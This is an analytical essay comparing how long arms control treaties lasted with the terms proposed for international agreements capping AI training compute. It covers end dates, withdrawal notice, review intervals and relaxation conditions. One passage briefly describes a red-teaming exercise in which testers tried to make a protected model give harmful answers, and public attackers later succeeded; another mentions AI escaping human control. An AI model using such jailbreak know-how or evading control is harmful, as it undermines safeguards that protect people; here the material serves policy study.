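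The ABM Treaty ended for political reasons, but its permanence may have helped it last longer. If it had had a 25-year term, it would have needed a new agreement in 1997. President Clinton wanted to keep the treaty, but many Republican senators did not, and renewal might well have required the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The treaty could easily have ended then, four or five years before Bush withdrew from it.

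The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its duration and withdrawal terms closely followed those of the ABM Treaty. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

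The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but Article XI allowed on-site inspections for only 13 years after entry into force, so they stopped in 2001. The inspections covered declared sites and might not have caught a missile developed elsewhere. Still, when the dispute began, neither government could use them to help settle it.

### A naval treaty with a first exit date

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It set the battleship tonnage of the first three in the ratio 5:5:3. Under Article XXIII, the treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and then continue unless one of the five gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. This differs somewhat from the fixed 1936 expiry that writers often describe.

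Japan's navy resented the ratio and wanted equality. When talks in London in 1934 did not produce it, Japan gave notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the first opportunity. Its designers had already begun work on the *Yamato*, which became one of the two largest battleships ever built. Japan's conduct was close to what American officials told Italy in 1967 about governments that know when a treaty will stop binding them.

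The clause set the date on which the treaty ended, and it meant that one country's departure ended everyone's obligations. But the treaty ended for political reasons. In March 1933 Japan had given notice that it would leave the League of Nations, whose Covenant had no end date and also required two years' notice. Since Japan left the League even though the Covenant was permanent, a permanent naval treaty probably would not have kept its navy within the ratio.

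### New START and its single extension

New START, which capped the long-range warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy, entered into force on 5 February 2011. Article XIV set its term at ten years and allowed the parties to extend it by up to five. It also included the usual clause letting either party withdraw, on three months' notice, if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. The two governments extended the treaty for the full five years in 2021, two days before it would have lapsed.

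In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START. It stopped sharing data on its forces but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump declined the offer and said he wanted a wider arrangement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

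In *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), the Russian ambassador Gennady Gatilov blames Washington for the lapse and says that American officials have confirmed they are ready to load stored warheads back onto missiles. A source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said that by August there was no dialogue at all. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

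Of all these agreements, New START offers the best evidence that an end date matters. Neither government withdrew, even during the war in Ukraine. The treaty ended because it required a new agreement to continue, and relations were too poor to produce one. The text made this worse by allowing only one extension, whereas its predecessor, START I, had allowed any number of successive five-year extensions. If New START had been permanent, one of the two presidents would have had to withdraw to end it, a more conspicuous step than letting it expire. Trump might have done so, since he had already withdrawn the United States from the INF Treaty, but he would have had to give reasons and then wait.

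### The Iran deal and its staggered dates

The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a politically binding arrangement between Iran and six other countries, together with the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limits ended at different times:

| Commitment | Length |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
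| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent, and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Never to seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons | Permanent |

Iran had thus already accepted, in almost the same words, the sentence that it refused to accept at the 2026 review conference.

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018, when every limit in the table still had more than seven years to run. Iran began to exceed the limits on enrichment and stockpiles in July 2019. A change of American president ended the bargain, but the end dates had weakened support for it from the beginning. When he announced the withdrawal, Trump called the deal's sunset provisions "totally unacceptable", saying that Iran could comply fully and still be close to a bomb when the limits expired.

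An end date also affected the timing of the last crisis. The deal's members could restore United Nations sanctions through a special procedure, but only until 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August, seven weeks before it expired, and the sanctions returned in September. Without that deadline, the three countries might have kept negotiating.

### Comparing the five

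| Agreement | Stated duration | Time in force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 30 years | American withdrawal |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | 31 years | American withdrawal after a dispute over Russian compliance |
| Washington Naval Treaty | To 1936, then until notice | 13 years | Japanese notice at the first opportunity |
| New START | 10 years, with up to 5 more | 15 years | End date, with no agreement on a successor |
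| Iran deal | 10 to 25 years for most limits | Just over 2 years before the American exit | American withdrawal, then Iranian breaches |

The permanent treaties lasted about twice as long as the longest of the others. But five cases chosen for their fame cannot establish a rule, and in four of them a government ended the agreement unilaterally. A government determined to leave can do so without an end date. The date matters more when a government dislikes an agreement too much to renew it but not enough to withdraw from it, which may describe both presidents' attitude to New START.

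Counting each treaty separately also makes short-term agreements look less durable than they were. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles on the same day as the permanent ABM Treaty. When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, both announced that they would keep observing it. They treated its unratified successor, SALT II, in much the same way until the United States exceeded the limits in November 1986. START I was in force from 1994 to 2009 and New START from 2011 to 2026. Agreed limits on long-range weapons therefore applied for about 44 of the 53 years after October 1972, compared with 30 years for the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences.

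The two governments made the offensive agreement short because they had not settled the terms of a full treaty. Comparisons between much larger numbers of agreements have the same problem, since governments do not assign durations at random.

### How common end dates are

The best data come from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, whose learning model supports a limited first term. She randomly sampled 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. The agreements were concluded between 1925 and 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. Two separate sets of coders recorded the problems each agreement had to solve and the terms its drafters chose.

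Most of the agreements have an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, puts the share at just over half for environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent for economic ones. About 70 per cent of the sample have a withdrawal clause, and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a member set aside its obligations for a time without leaving. The NPT is easier to leave than most agreements with a notice period, because it requires only three months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts four months at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements.

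Koremenos found in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that states choose end dates more often when the future is harder to predict. She classed 60 per cent of the agreements she studied as facing high uncertainty, either because outside events could greatly change who gained from them or because nobody knew how they would work in practice.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, used this finding to criticise a study by the legal scholar Julian Nyarko. Nyarko had found that American treaties stayed longer on the government's list of those in force than executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. He concluded that treaties were the more reliable form of commitment. Koremenos replied that he had left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements disappeared from the list because they had done their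 work. She compared this with a patient who stops going to hospital because a broken limb has healed.

Her main example is coffee. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas for a limited period. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. She argues that the two sides could never have settled on permanent quotas. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The cooperation continued for about 25 years, although none of the agreements lasted very long.

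She adds that a permanent agreement may last because it requires little of its members. Her example is the convention against racial discrimination, which in her view changed American behaviour less than the coffee agreements did. The same argument applies to parts of the NPT, such as Article VI, which has survived since 1970 partly because it is difficult to prove that anyone has broken it.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

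States tend to choose long terms for agreements they expect to comply with, and shorter terms where they foresee trouble. Permanent agreements would therefore last longer even if having no end date did nothing to preserve them.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose states conclude 100 agreements on calm subjects, where one in ten collapses within 25 years, and 100 on turbulent subjects, where half do. Suppose also that an end date has no effect on these chances, and that states make 80 of the calm agreements permanent but only 20 of the turbulent ones.

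| | Calm subjects | Turbulent subjects | Total collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 permanent agreements | 8 of 80 collapse | 10 of 20 collapse | 18 |
| 100 agreements with an end date | 2 of 20 collapse | 40 of 80 collapse | 42 |

In this example, agreements with an end date collapse more than twice as often as permanent ones, even though the date has no effect on whether any of them collapses. A researcher who compared calm agreements only with other calm ones, and turbulent agreements only with other turbulent ones, would find the same collapse rate with or without an end date. This comparison is much harder to make with real agreements, because nobody can measure exactly how much trouble the negotiators expected.

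Researchers have met the same difficulty in asking whether the NPT works. States that never wanted nuclear weapons were the most willing to join, so a low rate of weapons programmes among members could reflect who joined rather than the treaty's effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using yearly data on individual states. They estimated each government's general willingness to commit itself from its record of joining other treaties, and adjusted for it when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

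CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes two ways the treaty may limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Inspections reduce uncertainty about other states' actions and make cheating riskier, and domestic politics can also discourage a government from breaking its commitment. But the statistical evidence for this effect rests on few cases. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that governments hide their weapons programmes, so scholars disagree about which states had one and when it began. Reclassifying a handful of cases can change the findings.

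Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is good but not conclusive evidence that the NPT restrains its members. It cannot show whether permanence contributes to this, because at any given time the treaty has had the same duration for every member. Only comparing the years before and after 1995 could help, and the end of the Cold War would distort that comparison. Secret nuclear work came to light in Iraq and North Korea before the extension and in Libya, Iran and Syria after it.

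## Proposed terms for how long an AI agreement should last

Researchers who have drafted international agreements to limit AI disagree about duration as much as governments did in 1967. One draft would last indefinitely, while another would end after five years unless its members decided otherwise. Depending on the draft, a departing member would have to give between four and twelve months' notice.

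Most of these proposals limit the computation developers may use to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. The count is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be, but inspectors can check it because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips.

Most proposals also treat the limits as temporary, because more powerful AI could bring large benefits once developers can build it safely. Finke calls a condition for loosening the limits a "relaxation condition". The same paper surveys arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and finds none that listed criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose, so drafters of an AI agreement have little precedent to follow.

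### A permanent agreement that is hard to leave

The strictest terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American research group, expects superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus.

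The agreement would be "of unlimited duration". Scher and colleagues note that this is common in treaties, but their main reason is that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would therefore prepare for a halt that could last decades, and let world leaders end it early if they came to believe a shorter one was acceptable. Even if researchers quickly learned to control such systems, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

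One objection is that AI could soon do the safety research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them means taking more of the risk that the research is meant to remove. This is a good reason not to fix a short term in advance, but a weaker reason to expect a halt of decades, since the same uncertainty means the work could also go faster than they think.

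They suggest four conditions for lifting the limits:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) that has solved problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution

Leaders might add others, such as a plan for unemployment. But these conditions appear only in the commentary, not in the treaty text. A technical body can change the computing thresholds unless the Council vetoes the change, and any fundamental revision needs the Council's consensus. The United States or China could therefore keep the limits in place for as long as it liked, whatever the state of safety research. The consensus rule does protect against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement, as Scher and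 colleagues say. There is also a case for leaving the conditions out, because a Council with years of evidence should judge better than drafters can now. But a government deciding whether to sign would not know what it had to achieve to be free of the limits.

The draft would make leaving difficult. It copies the NPT's grounds for withdrawal but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must help the other members certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous systems. It must also hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it works towards superintelligence after leaving, other members may still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against it.

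Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one country's departure could lead others to follow it in a race. They concede that barriers can fail, as sanctions did with North Korea, and that their certification rules go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. The obvious weakness of the rules is that they depend on the cooperation of a government that has just decided to leave, perhaps because it wants to build the systems the agreement restricts.

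They mention some stronger measures that would not need its goodwill. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. The draft leaves these measures out to keep deterrence to a minimum. Including them would make withdrawal much less dangerous for the remaining members, though governments might be reluctant to give a rival that much control when they join.

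### Five years to write the conditions

Finke proposes a shorter, five-year agreement, signed by China and the members of NATO, that would also cap training computation. At the start, the members would set up an organisation to draft relaxation conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The members would then need to agree to the conditions. If they could not do so within five years, they could extend the agreement by two more years or end it.

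The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members did not know enough to choose specific limits, so they committed mainly to research, and two years later they adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the conditions for lifting them. A few years under the limits would also show how they affect safety research, which should help the organisation write better conditions.

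The default rule is not entirely clear. Since the agreement "should end after 5 years", it would presumably lapse if members agreed on neither conditions nor an extension. The proposal does not cover a deadlock that continues after seven years. A member that wanted to be free of the limits could therefore reject every condition and wait. Finke suggests that the agreement could name a smaller group of members whose consent would be enough. This would keep a minor member from using that tactic, but a member of the group could still use it.

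### Rating seven kinds of condition

To choose between possible conditions, Finke uses four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition reflects the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer, or someone tries to stop it from being satisfied.
- **Verifiability:** whether members can tell, from evidence they all trust, that the condition has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
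- **Precedent:** whether earlier agreements have used such a condition successfully.

Accuracy matters most, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect it to raise economic growth substantially. Governments that expected less growth from AI would have less reason to care about accuracy, because they would lose less if the limits stayed in place too long.

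| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No incidents of harm from AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
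| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they are not fully consistent. The paper rates the precedent for an agreement without a relaxation condition as medium in its table but low in its text. Under the general law of treaties, the members could still end such an agreement if they all consented.

A fixed time limit is easy to verify but does not depend on whether AI has become safer. Finke adds that developers who expected the agreement's limits to lapse could use the remaining time to prepare for faster work afterwards, and that lobbyists could organise around the expiry date. The members might have to limit those preparations too.

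Ten years without incidents would reveal little about much stronger models, because the agreement would have allowed only weaker ones. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. A global project would reduce competition between companies, but it would still need its own rules on when to proceed. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

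Progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition with a high rating for accuracy. Members could appoint a council of experts to judge it, but they would have to decide what to ask. If the council had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, governments might disagree with how it weighed unemployment against extinction, or find it too cautious. Finke therefore considers narrower tests:

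- Developers might have to prove mathematically that a system meets certain safety requirements, though many people in the field treat this as unworkable.
- They might have to explain a capable model's outputs completely in terms of concepts that people can understand.
- A capable model might have to withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful material.

The details of the last test matter a great deal. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A condition based only on the first exercise might have led members to relax the limits too early.

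Finke ranks the criteria but doesn't weight them. If high, medium and low ratings are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and the weights are 4 for accuracy, 3 for sovereignty, 2 for verifiability and 1 for precedent, then progress in preparedness would score 23 out of 30, an absence of incidents 21 and a fixed time limit 19. Nobody yet knows how to write the highest-scoring condition precisely, which explains why the proposal gives an organisation five years to work on it.

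### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke based the notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data centre. If a country outside the agreement that had been far behind obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data centre to house them, the members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre using a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, was 12 months, but one frontier data centre had taken about four months. Finke used the shorter figure. The paper's appendix wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months instead of three, but the calculation does not use that number.

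The result depends heavily on where the members set the limit. Finke assumes a limit close to what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far lower. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so 1,000 of them would reach that limit in about a month. A company could install 1,000 chips in much less than four months, so the same reasoning would lead to a notice period of weeks.

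The two drafts set such different notice periods because they are meant to protect different countries. Finke wants a member to be able to react to an outsider, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Scher and colleagues want to protect the members that stay, who need time to make sure the departing state's chips are gone. Their draft deals with outsiders through export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, force. If those measures failed, a member bound by a year's notice would have a strong reason to break the agreement instead of leaving it properly.

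### How often to review the limits

Even a permanent agreement would need frequent changes, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. An earlier draft by Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, bans systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulates those above 10²¹. To account for such gains in efficiency, it requires members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the upper threshold. Miotti describes both thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and expects dangerous systems to require less computation over time.

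Scher and colleagues provide for a review conference only every three years, though they chose this over the NPT's five because AI changes quickly, and they accept that it may need to be shorter still. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The difference between one year and three matters a great deal at that rate. Take a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP when the agreement begins, ten times the limit in both drafts:

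| Years after the start | Computation needed for the same ability | Allowed under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 3 | 0.37 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

The model falls below the limit shortly after the second year. If members met every year, they could lower the limit in time, but a conference in the third year would come about 11 months too late.

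The MIRI draft has other ways to avoid this. Its restrictions on research should slow the improvement, and its technical body can change the thresholds between conferences. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the head of that body can also make emergency changes to key thresholds, which last up to 30 days unless the Council approves them. The conference therefore mainly lets the other members comment on how the agreement is working, since they can only recommend amendments to the Council.

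The 2023 draft would eventually transfer decisions on thresholds to an international agency, whose creation the members promise to negotiate in good faith. The agency could lift the upper threshold if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence, so it would be judging its own work. Another article bans both kinds of AI outright, and the draft has no procedure for removing that ban. The draft sets no end date. A member can leave on six months' notice but must state the extraordinary events behind its decision.

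Some proposals combine review with a much higher threshold. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports a suggestion by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, that countries use a common reference band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Countries would also consider what a system can do, and would review the band as algorithms improve. The band starts at 100 times the limit in the two treaty drafts, so it would leave much more development unrestricted.

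### Target dates and triggers

Other plans name a period without making it the legal term of a treaty. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would allow several companies in different countries to continue developing AI slowly and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's writers, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence creates.

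According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers would spend a cautious decade on alignment and on spreading power widely while keeping the process reversible. The planners therefore hope superintelligence will arrive in 2040, but they do not present that year as a date when restrictions should lapse regardless of the danger. A reader commenting on *AI 2040*, the plan itself, thinks they expect the treaty to fall apart eventually. If so, much of the treaty's value would lie in what people managed to do before then.

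*A Narrow Path*, another plan for preventing human extinction from AI, seeks a response that would solve the problem "for at least 20 years". This too is a goal for the policies, which a government could pursue through a permanent treaty or several shorter ones.

A treaty could also set a condition for when its limits begin. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty that would affect development only when models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would decide whether a model was safe. Governments might sign such a treaty more readily because it would restrict them little at first. But the institutes would have to recognise the danger in time, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. They prefer to set low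 limits in advance.

### What governments have agreed and discussed

Governments have already negotiated one binding AI treaty, although it does not limit how powerful AI may become. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, requires its members to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use.

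The convention has no end date. A member can leave at any time without giving a reason. Its departure takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period, so a government whose notice arrived on 10 January would leave on 1 May. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, members must report on what they have done. They must also consult one another "periodically", but the text sets no interval for their conferences, which meet when necessary or when a majority asks. An amendment must be approved by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and accepted by every member.

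These terms are looser than those in the researchers' drafts, which is reasonable. A member that leaves may weaken protection for its own citizens, but it does not gain a technological lead that other members must race to match.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026 the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified the convention.

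The United States and China, whose agreement matters most for any limit on advanced AI, were at an earlier stage in 2026. The Center for American Progress reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to lead the American side of an AI dialogue following the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, though another report denied that the dialogue would take place. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection applies to a unilateral pause, which Scher and colleagues agree would achieve little. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

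Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expected the process to take at least one to two years and to produce something other than a single arms control treaty. It noted that China still had no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems. Both governments would need institutions that could define thresholds and test models before they could carry out most of the review and relaxation clauses researchers have proposed.

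### The terms compared

The table covers the three researchers' drafts and the Council of Europe's convention.

| Agreement | Initial term | Default rule | Who decides on changes | Review interval | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Continues | Executive Council, by consensus; technical body for thresholds, subject to veto | 3 years | 12 months, with certification |
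| Finke | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | Apparently lapses | Members, on conditions drafted by a new organisation | None set | 4 months |
| Miotti | No end date | Continues | International agency, once it exists | At least yearly | 6 months |
| Council of Europe | No end date | Continues | Committee of Ministers and every member | None fixed | 3 to 4 months |

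## Whether the lessons of 1995 apply to an AI agreement

An end date for the NPT would have released the non-nuclear states from their promise not to build weapons, and any leverage the end date gave them came from that release. Most drafts of an AI agreement would restrict the countries that lead in the technology, so an end date would release those countries.

### Who an end date would release

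Under the drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues, every member accepts the same limit on training, but the limit would restrict some members far more than others. American and Chinese companies would have to stop work they are doing now, while a country with no large data centres could not do that work anyway. When the agreement ended, the United States and China could resume within months. Either country, if willing to let the agreement lapse, could therefore ask the other members for concessions in return for renewing it.

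The leaders' sacrifice would also grow during the term. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth would otherwise have continued, by the end of a five-year agreement developers would be giving up runs about 3,000 times larger than those they gave up at the start. Shortages of money and electricity would probably keep runs from growing that much, but the temptation to let the agreement lapse would still increase.

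The leaders' threat has the same weakness as the non-nuclear states' threat in 1995. A government convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone would not want the agreement to end, and the other members would know that. The leader that worried least about AI would therefore have the most bargaining power.

Governments could instead copy the NPT more closely. A few countries would go on developing advanced AI under shared rules, and the rest would forgo it in exchange for some of the benefits. An end date would then free the rest to develop advanced AI, but they would struggle to do so. In 1995 about 60 countries had nuclear facilities, whereas *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. A state released from its promise would still have to buy chips, probably from the countries it had been bargaining with. The main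 exceptions are countries that supply the chip industry. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines and could threaten to let them be sold more freely.

| Agreement | Who gives up most | Who could bargain over renewal | What limits their power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Non-nuclear states able to build a weapon | Non-nuclear states voting together | They need the treaty for their own security |
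| AI agreement with one limit for everyone | Leading AI states | The leader that worries least about AI | Its own fear of a race |
| AI agreement that reserves advanced AI for a few | The other states | The other states, especially chip suppliers | Most of them cannot make chips |

Someone who thinks 1995 is a good guide could point out that even a common limit on training leaves the leaders with better models, more chips and more engineers than anyone else, which other states may resent. But governments accept permanence more readily when a treaty binds every member equally, as the treaty banning nuclear weapons does. A common limit would therefore give states that are behind in AI less reason to want an end date than the NPT gave states without nuclear weapons, and an end date would do less for them.

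### Choosing a term when forecasts fail

The Soviet Union collapsed during the NPT's first 25 years, but the thing the treaty prohibited, a nuclear explosive, stayed much the same. AI is hard to predict even 18 months ahead. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that nearly all had predicted slower progress than occurred. In August 2025, Todd had joined a forecasting panel and predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI systems reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

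Researchers in the field did no better at forecasting progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a great unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

These errors are a strong argument against a 25-year term, since members would spend most of it under rules written for a technology that no longer existed. They are a weaker argument for a five-year term, which also relies on a forecast that members will know by then whether to continue and will not need to decide sooner. The right time for a conference could easily be three years earlier or later than planned, given that forecasts about mathematics may have been wrong by 28 years.

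Forecasters were more accurate about AI's effect on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. An agreement that covers both dangerous abilities and mass unemployment might therefore need to review them on different timetables.

### How fast a computing limit weakens

An AI agreement can fail while still in force, because better algorithms steadily make a fixed limit on computation less effective. Nothing similar happened to the NPT's ban on making a bomb.

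Estimates of the speed differ widely. The table applies them to a model that needs ten times the permitted computation on the day an agreement begins.

| Source | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until the model is within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's range of published estimates | 3 to 60 times | 2.1 years to 7 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | About 10 times (median) | 1 year |
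| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 3.3 years to 15 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, for small training runs | Less than about 1.5 times | At least 5.5 years |

The median of 10 comes from very few models, whose individual estimates ran from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". The last row needs more explanation. Earlier research had found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing the period's main innovations from a small model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Even with other innovations from published research included, the total gain at small scale was less than a hundredfold.

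Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. If progress in algorithms depends on ever larger training runs, a cap on their size should also slow that progress.

This is the best reason to think that a fixed limit could last, but relying on it would be risky. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thousands of times fewer than leading models have, so the researchers had to extrapolate to larger sizes. They measured slow progress at a scale far below a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the history they set out to explain ends in 2023. Improvements also arrive unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that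 the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress at once.

### Adjusting the limit instead of ending the agreement

The best precedent for an agreement that keeps up with its subject is the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). It has no end date, but members can tighten its limits through a procedure called adjustment:

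1. At least every four years, members assess the limits using reports from expert panels, which they convene at least a year beforehand.
2. Any proposed adjustment goes to all members at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. Members try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
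4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the depositary circulates it.

The NPT has no equivalent of the last step, since its amendments bind only the states that ratify them. A member of the Montreal Protocol that dislikes an adjustment can leave on a year's notice after carrying out the first limits for four years, though Finke notes that no member has ever left.

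Members adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original text required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s. Through adjustments, members cut the limit to zero from January 1996, apart from essential uses. They did not have to ratify a new treaty or vote on whether the old one should survive.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol changed who could approve an adjustment. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the largest users. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, published by the Ozone Secretariat, instead required separate majorities of developing and developed countries. The members of an AI agreement would face the same choice. If they weighted votes by computing power, the United States and China could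 together decide every adjustment, whereas separate majorities would let the other members block one.

The ozone timetable would be too slow for AI. Members adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the six months' notice before the vote, the process took at least 14 months. In that time, the computation needed for a given AI ability would fall by a factor of 3.6 if it falls threefold a year, or nearly 15 if it falls tenfold a year.

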